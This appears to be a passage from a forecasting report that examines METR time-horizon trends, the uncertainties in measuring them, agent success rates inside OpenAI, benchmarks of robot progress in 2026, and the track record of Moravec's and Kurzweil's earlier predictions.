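Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the earliest AI models, predicting the later ones, then adding one more model to the data and repeating the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Nagy and colleagues had compared formulas for technology costs in much the same way.

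On the first three measures, the two separate lines performed best overall. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several of the steepening curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise new growth rate. Its general conclusion held when it changed which models it counted and how it handled the gaps between releases.

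WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's constraints are unusual. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML scores into task lengths, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and finds that a single curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 very well. The time horizon doubled about every five months throughout. On this measure, AI was already improving faster than METR's trend of doubling every seven months before reasoning models appeared.

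### A burst followed by a faster trend

Epoch AI's result partly supports both sides of the larger dispute. The jump that came with reasoning models resembles the isolated advances that Brooks describes, and no doubling period measured before it would have predicted it. After the jump, however, reasoning models improved regularly enough for a new straight line to forecast their progress well. AI Impacts also found a jump followed by regular improvement in superconductors.

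Epoch AI described the break after it happened, which is very different from predicting it. To draw the two lines, Epoch AI had to know which models were reasoning models, and no forecaster could have known that in early 2024 because the first ones came out later that year. The test therefore gives little support to the claim that the trend was predictable all along, but it does support measuring a new doubling period soon after a break and using it for a short while.

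The steepening curves could also mean that progress has been speeding up smoothly, and that the apparent jump is only the point where the speedup became visible. With so few models, it would be hard to tell a jump from a smooth speedup. The difference would matter a great deal a few years ahead, since a jump gives a new constant doubling period, while a smooth speedup gives one that keeps shrinking. Even if a new trend is real, it may be temporary. The fast phase of genome sequencing lasted about four years, and reasoning models had existed for only about a year and a half when Epoch AI did its test.

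Three of the four measures are also limited because they consist largely of programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, and developers can use such checks as a reward when they train models. Epoch AI warns that progress on work without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

### What the ECI adds

The ECI depends less on one organisation's choice of tasks than METR's horizons do. Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

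A linear rise in ECI and an exponential rise in METR's time horizon can describe the same progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. These figures are close to METR's doubling period of 131 days (4.3 months) and its latest figure of 3.6 months. The agreement is not fully independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, but it suggests that the faster pace is not peculiar to METR's tasks.

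It is less clear whether the pace is still rising. OpenAI's figure is 17% above Epoch AI's, but it covers a shorter, more recent period and uses a different version of the index. METR measured a much larger acceleration at Anthropic, but its measurement covers only that company's models.

### How far the horizons can be wrong

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the range spans about 15 months of progress.

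Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If METR had drawn a different set, Opus 4.6 might have scored very differently, but so might the models before and after it. The ranges therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better on the same tasks.

In its March 2026 check, METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the results, and most gave shorter horizons for the newest models. The method can behave strangely near the limit of the task set. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, an improvement on its real results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

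This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails one, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the failure less improbable, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. There were no tasks over 30 hours to constrain that end of the curve. The same flattening makes the 80% horizon too short, and in METR's test it almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

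A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. When METR excluded its published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected the model was simply very good at a handful of optimisation problems.

Estimates of how long tasks take people add more noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its expert estimates fall within a factor of four. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set while being timed. Correcting for this noise and leaving out the published tasks would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR is very uncertain about the size of the correction.

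The doubling period is much more robust than any single horizon. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, all the horizons halve, but the time between doublings does not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling periods moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47% longer.

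Errors that grow with task length distort the doubling period more. Suppose METR's lengths are right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for the longest ones. The rise from one hour to 27 hours would then be a rise to only 13.5, and the doubling period over those 20 months would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. ErnestScribbler suggests METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause this kind of error, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

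### Tidy tasks

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He points out that a computer must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and they rarely include limits on resources or penalties for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

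METR agrees with much of this and had listed these differences itself. It says that its tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than real economically valuable work. Its task times for humans fit a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project, so someone who knows it well may need far less. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

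The main defence of the trend is that trends in other fields look similarly exponential, even though the horizons differ widely. If messiness only divides every horizon by a constant, AI will reach each forecast horizon later, but the doubling period will stay the same. Witkin's objection shows that a 12-hour horizon does not prove that AI can do a 12-hour piece of somebody's job. It would undermine the trend only if AI were improving more slowly on messy work than on tidy work.

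METR's November tasks began to test models on work that is hard to score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such work too. But a single low score shows only how well models did at one time, and estimating a doubling period for this work requires a series of scores.

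### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam used AI companies' records of how agents perform on real work for their staff to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth. He puts the real horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Projections from the ECI to METR's scale were roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

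Naam got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in the agents' tools. Both corrections narrow the gap, but even doubling the result again would leave it at 16-fold.

OpenAI's own numbers support his figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. In a November update, OpenAI reported success rates for two ranges of task length. Fitting METR's logistic formula to those rates, with the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length, gives approximate horizons.

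| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October curve reaches 80% at 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted estimate. The match is partly luck, because the curve is based on only two points and 16 minutes lies far outside their range. Still, it shows that the short horizon does not depend on an unusual adjustment. Naam's figure for Google, which comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with a Gemini model, covers only one period, so it gives no growth rate.

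Naam's claim about slow growth holds at an 80% success rate but not at lower rates. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on 4- to 8-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third, which would mean doubling about every 19 months.

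That last number is extremely sensitive to the March success rate on the longer tasks. If that rate had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have nearly doubled by October, with a doubling period of about eight months. Naam also had OpenAI's monthly results for shorter tasks, which are a better basis for his claim than these two ranges. METR expected 50% and 80% horizons to follow similar trends, and on its own tasks they mostly have. If the two trends are diverging in real work, agents are learning to complete harder tasks some of the time much faster than they are becoming reliable at easier ones.

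Some of the 33-fold gap reflects how each organisation measures task length and success. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold adjustment would shrink the gap to about threefold. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine, which could raise or lower the success rate. Its researchers may also include less detail in their requests than METR includes in its instructions, because they expect to steer the agent as it works. In the six months to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4- to 8-hour tasks.

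Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. By broader category, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If staff moved a fifth of their requests from monitoring runs to writing code to run finished models, the overall success rate would fall by 11 percentage points even if the agents stayed the same. The overall rate could therefore understate or exaggerate progress, depending on whether staff shifted towards harder or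 easier requests.

For a forecaster, the growth rate matters more than the present gap. A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If horizons in real work double every five months, agents at OpenAI will take about two years to reach the level that the benchmark projections give for today. At eight months per doubling, they would take more than three years, and at 19 months, about eight years.

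## Progress in robotics: slower than in software, with a sudden gain in late 2026

METR's time horizons measure work that people do on a computer. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for a wider range of fields, and found very different rates. The horizon doubled about every three months on practice papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and about every 20 months for Full Self-Driving, the system that steers Tesla's cars under a driver's supervision. Over five years, the first rate would give a millionfold gain and the second an eightfold one.

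METR didn't test any cars. It used a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with data from two tracking apps to find the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and a person takes over. It left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and motorway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles an hour to convert distance into time. The result is k, the average number of minutes between disengagements. If the risk is the same in every minute, the chance of driving for t minutes without a disengagement is

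P(t) = e^(−t/k)

which falls to one half when t is k · ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes.

Owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, which would make the horizon look longer than it is. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for a comparison. The 20-month doubling period therefore applies only to Tesla's system, and other self-driving cars may have improved at a different rate.

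A field can have short horizons and still improve quickly. When AI models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but doubled about as often. In one test of this kind, more than 75% of the failures examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. Robots have similar trouble picking things up.

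Self-driving was the only field in the comparison with results from everyday use. The benchmarks barely measure the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also thought researchers may tend to build benchmarks for fields where progress is about to happen, which would leave some of the slowest fields out of the comparison.

### Why robots may improve on a different schedule

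Developers can train language models on text that people have already written, but there is no similar store of recorded robot movements. In "Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year 'Data Gap' in Robotics" (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. His estimate is about right for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading that many words at 230 a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years.

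The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first robot model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024, or little more than one year. In November 2025 another start-up, Generalist, reported 270,000 hours, or 31 years. The gap is closing fast by this measure, but an hour of reading and an hour of movement are hardly comparable. Goldberg thinks engineers should first get robots working with conventional methods, so that the robots collect data while they earn money. He co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots of this kind.

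Collecting training data is laborious because someone usually has to steer a robot through the task repeatedly. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

Testing is slow too. A computer can run hundreds of language-model tests at once, but after most robot trials a person has to put the objects back. The start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Precise results require more trials than that. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials could have a true success rate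 from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials the range narrows to 88.0–91.8%, but at Pantograph's pace these would take nearly ten days. Simulated trials are much faster, but engineers have to model friction, weight and contact accurately, and a robot that works in simulation may still fail in reality.

Most robots also have to be very reliable before they can work unsupervised. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates from interviews with roboticists that warehouse robots already in commercial use succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Going from 90% to 99.9% reduces failures from one in ten to one in a thousand, which takes 6.6 halvings. If the failure rate halved every 20 months, as it did for Tesla's cars, this would take 11 years. If it halved every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling period for software, this would take two years.

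Batteries and motors don't improve just because chips do. In "Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline" (2021), Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found that the price of storing a given amount of energy fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, which halves it every five years. But a cheaper battery doesn't necessarily last longer. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots can work for two hours on one charge, and wheeled robots for 10 to 20 hours.

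Many humanoid robots have to stop before their batteries run out because their motors overheat. A year or two ago, the widely used Unitree G1 could carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes and then had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes, according to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. By July 2026 it could work for five to 15 minutes and then needed ten minutes to cool down. The share of time it can work has risen from at most 14% to at least 33%. It more than doubled in a year or two, which is fast, but it can't double twice more because it would exceed 100%.

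### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most of today's factory robots because those repeat programmed movements. Six of the tasks illustrate the range of ratings.

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
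| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots and drones serve paying customers in small areas |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
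| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Different robots have done different parts of the job |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in the lab | Robots can plug cables into exposed ports, but none has tried the whole task |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot holds planks in position while a person drives the screws |

Robots do well in warehouses because companies can design the building around them. They are also good at navigating, since a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without any harm, while one reaching for a glass can't. One system plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL says its humanoids connect flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability. Working inside a computer case is harder because the robot has little room and can't see well.

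Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer to new objects and places the main obstacle to wider use. A robot that opens a lock in a video may have practised on the same lock. Laundry folding is one of the few exceptions, since a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. A Galbot robot that Understanding AI's reporter watched in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse was more typical. It took about 40 seconds to move each box, and Galbot had to retrain it for every new product, which the company said took only five minutes.

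Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people at handling objects. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but it would still need to work at 40% of human speed to match one eight-hour shift. At a quarter of human speed, it would do only five hours of human work a day. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can fold the laundry while everyone is out.

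These ratings describe a single date, so they don't give a rate of progress. Stanford University's AI Index offers one of the few comparisons over time. Robots' success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 48% in 2022 to 89.4%, according to ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026). The odds of success (successes per failure) therefore rose from 0.9 to 8.4, which is 3.2 doublings in three or four years, or roughly one a year.

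The same article says that robots can complete only about 12% of tasks in real homes. That figure matches the best score for complete tasks on Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in household chores that also takes place in simulation. If the article's figure is that score, the gap between 89% and 12% is mostly due to comparing short, simple tasks with long ones, and is little evidence of how much worse robots do outside a simulator.

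Even experts have found it hard to judge how long robots will take to learn a particular skill. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as peeling an orange or making a peanut butter sandwich, that he thought would require real advances. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them three and a half months later. Its robots had no sense of touch, which Holson had expected them to need for turning a key. He admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

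But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Holson set harder challenges in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of them.

Running speed has improved far more quickly. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The best robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds, so the record speed more than doubled in a year. Another gain of that size would bring the time below four seconds in 2027, an average of over 90 kilometres an hour. Speed therefore probably can't keep doubling at this rate for another year.

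Running is easier to improve than handling objects because the ground keeps its shape, while a bag of crisps changes shape when a robot grips it. The robots in Beijing had also been prepared for a narrow task. They ended the race by running into a barrier instead of slowing down, and one caught fire, according to Understanding Robots.

### The Robot Intelligence Index

In the summer of 2026, general language models were still very bad at moving a robot arm directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of several models on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models had to choose each movement themselves, and completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Anthropic adapted the tasks from a benchmark on which a specialised robot model had scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly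 good at robotics*.

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In a test by Robocurve, a start-up that tests robots, Astra succeeded in placing a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The odds of success were 361 times higher (19:1 rather than 1:19), although only on one easy task.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to measure the change across many benchmarks. Its Robot Intelligence Index rates policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. As in chess ratings, the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one policy will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

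odds = 10^(lead/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 120 points doubles the odds. Playground compares every new leader with π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. By November 2026 the leader was GPT-6.2 Astra, about 800 points ahead of π0, which gives odds of about 100 to 1.

Playground reports that the leader's odds against π0 grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. It also reports that the odds have doubled about every five weeks since September, but that rate would give only a sixfold gain in 13 weeks. A ninefold gain in that time is 3.2 doublings, or one about every four weeks. Playground got the five-week figure by fitting a curve to all the leaders since 1 September, and such a curve need not pass through the first or last of them.

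A forecaster in August 2026 who extended the previous year's trend, a 2.4-fold gain in 12 months, would have predicted a gain of 2.4^(1/4), or about 1.2-fold, over the next three months. Playground's longer trend, a doubling every five months over two years, implies about 1.5-fold. Both forecasts are far below the actual ninefold gain. At the previous year's pace, that gain would have taken two and a half years, until early 2029.

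The sudden gain was a large surprise for anyone planning a year ahead, but small by the standards of AI Impacts' history of technology. The index was a little over two years ahead of its earlier trend, while AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years.

Most of the gain came from two releases eight days apart, so a five-week doubling period makes progress look steadier than it was. Several policies had held the lead since September at odds of around 20 to 1. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and together they raised the top rating by 281 points. This increased the odds fivefold and accounted for 2.3 of the 3.2 doublings in the three months.

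Rising odds also don't mean that robots have become more capable by the same factor. A policy that beat π0 by one percentage point on every benchmark would have excellent odds against it but be barely more useful. Playground also gives a figure that is easier to interpret, based on five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. At the earlier pace, the share would have risen by two percentage points in those three months instead of 18.

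General language models now hold the top two places, and the models built specifically for robots are still improving at the slower two-year rate. This makes sense if a lack of robot data is holding the specialised models back. A language model starts with broad knowledge of objects and instructions, and it can control a robot by writing code. Among the 21 language models in the index, those better at coding generally also controlled robots better.

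The newest leaders, however, do much better than the earlier relationship with coding scores predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the predicted level, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which also improved greatly at coding, is close to the predicted level. Playground thinks some companies have begun to train their models specifically for robot control, although its data can't confirm this. OpenAI has moved its robotics researchers into its main research team because it found that general models could control robots directly, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). If companies had put little effort into robot control before, some of the gain may be a one-time effect of their new interest.

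Playground also has a commercial interest in its index. It invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it benefits from attention to its rankings. The benchmarks themselves have weaknesses that an index can't remove. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes how teams volunteered to judge policies for the RoboArena leaderboard but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons.

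The choice of tasks can decide which model ranks first. In September GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, because it did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Specialised models were better at precise movements, and Understanding Robots suggests that a couple more tasks requiring them might have put one of those models first. GPT-6 Astra's weakness in precision may be shrinking among leading models. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold by November.

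### Tests by other groups

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, published a new robot test on 25 November, two days after Playground's article. Nine language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks by writing code, while a separate program kept the robot balanced. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, gives the scores, which include credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2.

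This is good evidence that the November gain was real. The test came out after the models did, so the companies can't have trained them on its published tasks. It doesn't confirm Playground's ninefold figure, though, because the two scales measure different things.

Tests by Nvidia also support the earlier gain in September. Its researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, without extra training on robot data, and it succeeded 74.8% of the time, according to unwire.hk. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 28.0% in Nvidia's tests, and the best specialised model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%. But Astra's successes cost about $36 each in computing. A simpler way of using the same model cost about $2 per success and worked 66.3% of the time, but it took more than 18 seconds for each decision, while the specialised models Nvidia tested take milliseconds.

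Robocurve's result with the block and the bowl suggests the same thing and comes from a physical robot. Like Playground, Robocurve hopes to build a business on measuring robots. According to its description on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, whoever builds the trusted measure will become "the reference everyone relies on".

### Tasks that remain unsolved

The same tests show how much robots still can't do. In Artificial Analysis's trials, no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the robot's fingers. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though the researchers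 had warned them.

Long jobs are harder still, because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. In October the best language models succeeded about a third of the time on LADDER tasks that required eight to ten actions in a row, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. A leading specialised model could move one object but almost never completed five or more actions. If all the actions were equally hard and independent, a one-in-three chance of completing nine would mean about 89% success on each. Raising that chance to 99% would require 99.9% success on each action, or about a hundredth as many failures.

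Another test, Robots' Last Exam, consists of complete jobs in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. Its makers published the first results on 28 November. None of the nine models tested finished any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated robot with a body and two arms, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*. With grippers that floated freely in the air, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one, so the difficulty lay in moving the body as well as in planning. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 short tasks taken from longer jobs.

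A livestreamed trial in a Shanghai convenience store had more mixed results. Six humanoids from the manufacturer Agibot completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours, or about 12 per robot per hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*. Of those tasks, 683 were greeting customers. The robots also made 147 coffees. But the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, wandered out of the shop and didn't return to its starting place. The robot that restocked shelves couldn't keep up.

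Language models' slowness limits what they can do with robots, even when they choose the right action. Balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, and Berman and colleagues found that language models could give one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Closing that gap would take about eight doublings in speed. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated each command, so their results show what a much faster model might do. The delay matters less for a fixed arm, which doesn't fall over between commands.

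Better control software can remove some of this delay without a better model. Robocurve let GPT-6 Astra adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once, then asked it to stand three bottles upright. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13. Successes rose from five to ten out of ten attempts, but with so few trials the true success rates could be much closer.

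On the hardest real-robot tasks in one version of RoboDojo, the best language model fully succeeds one time in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that the best model would succeed nine times in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, but only about one time in four at the slower pace measured over two years. The faster forecast depends heavily on two models released eight days apart.

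## How forecasts made from doubling periods have turned out

Playground's forecast for robots can be checked within a year. Many of the dates in older forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks have already passed. Such forecasts can be wrong about the input (how much computing people can buy), the capability (what machines can do with it) or deployment (how many people use the machines), and a forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

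### Moravec's computer

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 100 million MIPS before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for games, went on sale in January 2025 at $999. Its speed in MIPS depends on what counts as an instruction. Moravec meant a very basic step, such as adding two 10-digit numbers. Graphics cards multiply and add in a single step, which manufacturers count as two operations, and they run much faster on the shorter numbers that AI programs mostly use.

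| Way of counting | Speed of the $999 card | Share of Moravec's target |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, multiply-and-add as one instruction | 28 million MIPS | 28% |
| 32-bit numbers, multiply-and-add as two | 56 million MIPS | 56% |
| 16-bit numbers, on the card's AI circuits | 225 million MIPS | 225% |

The target falls inside this range. On the strictest count, the card is 1.8 doublings short, or about three years at the recent pace of AI chips, so Moravec's date holds up either way. The card also needs a computer to run in, but $1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of about $2,000 today, which roughly covers one.

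Graphics cards are the fairer comparison for Moravec's forecast because he derived his target from image processing, which they do very well. His forecast would have missed badly if chipmakers had relied on ordinary processors. Sixteen cores running at 5 billion cycles a second, with four instructions per cycle, reach 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of his target.

His earlier forecasts make the record look less impressive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought the brain needed 1 million MIPS, which an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10 million MIPS and expected a $10,000 computer to provide it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to his final figure of 100 million.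 The date moved from about 1984 to about 2030, partly because his estimate of the brain rose a hundredfold and partly because he stopped expecting anyone to spend billions of dollars.

The price of computing was the part of these forecasts that proved reliable. In 2004 Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers to reach 10 million MIPS for about $6 million. In 2017 Nvidia sold a card of about that speed, the GTX 1080 Ti, for $699. The price had halved 13 times in 13 years. This comparison slightly overstates the card's relative speed, because the card's figure is a theoretical peak and the cluster's was a test result.

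### Moravec's robots

Moravec expected four generations of "universal robots", each with a more powerful computer than the last. His article gives dates only for the first generation and for the arrival of human-level machines, but his 1999 book *Robot* dates all four generations.

| Generation | Computing power | Date | What Moravec expected | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | A person-sized robot that can do almost any simple chore | Machines for single chores, such as vacuuming |
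| Second | 100,000 MIPS | 2020 | Learns on the job from rewards and penalties | Mostly laboratory training before the robot starts work |
| Third | 5 million MIPS | 2030 | Learns by imitation and by rehearsing in simulation | Both methods are in wide use, for narrow skills |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | 2040 | Reasons abstractly and outperforms people at everything | Language models that reason well but handle objects badly |

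Moravec's first generation of robots is 16 years late, and a lack of computing can't be the reason, since ordinary laptops had passed 5,000 MIPS by 2010. Moravec listed delivering packages among the chores these robots would do. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that nobody had yet shown a robot, even in a laboratory, that could carry a package from a van into a house. He also knew of no home robot that could find its way through clutter and climb a single step. Robots improved a lot later in 2026, but they can still do almost no simple chores.

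Moravec also got the order of abilities wrong. He expected robots to do chores 30 years before they could reason abstractly, but machines can now prove theorems and still struggle to load a dishwasher. His image of AI as rising water, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, matched the actual order better than his timetable did.

Moravec was more accurate about the robot vacuum cleaner, which he expected to be one of the first consumer robots. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 with an 8-bit processor and no map of the home, so a useful robot needed far less computing than he had thought.

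Moravec said he would be wrong if computers matched the brain's computing power and robots still lacked some skill that animals have. By his own estimate of the brain's power, that is roughly true now. But he forecast human-level robots by 2040, which leaves 14 years for software to improve enough.

### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second around 2023. Adjusted for inflation since 2001, that was about $1,700, enough to buy Nvidia's RTX 4090, which performs 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second. The forecast was about 240 times too high, or 60 times if the card's faster 16-bit circuits count. His formula also implied that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match Moravec's lower estimate for the brain by about 2017, which was at least eight years too early on the stricter counts. Both men extended the same price trend,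 but Kurzweil assumed that its doubling period would keep shrinking.

Ray Kurzweil's dated forecasts of what AI could do have a mixed record. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he extended the steady rise in chess programs' ratings and concluded that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997. People had measured chess programs' skill for decades, so he could extrapolate it directly and did not have to estimate how much skill better hardware would produce.

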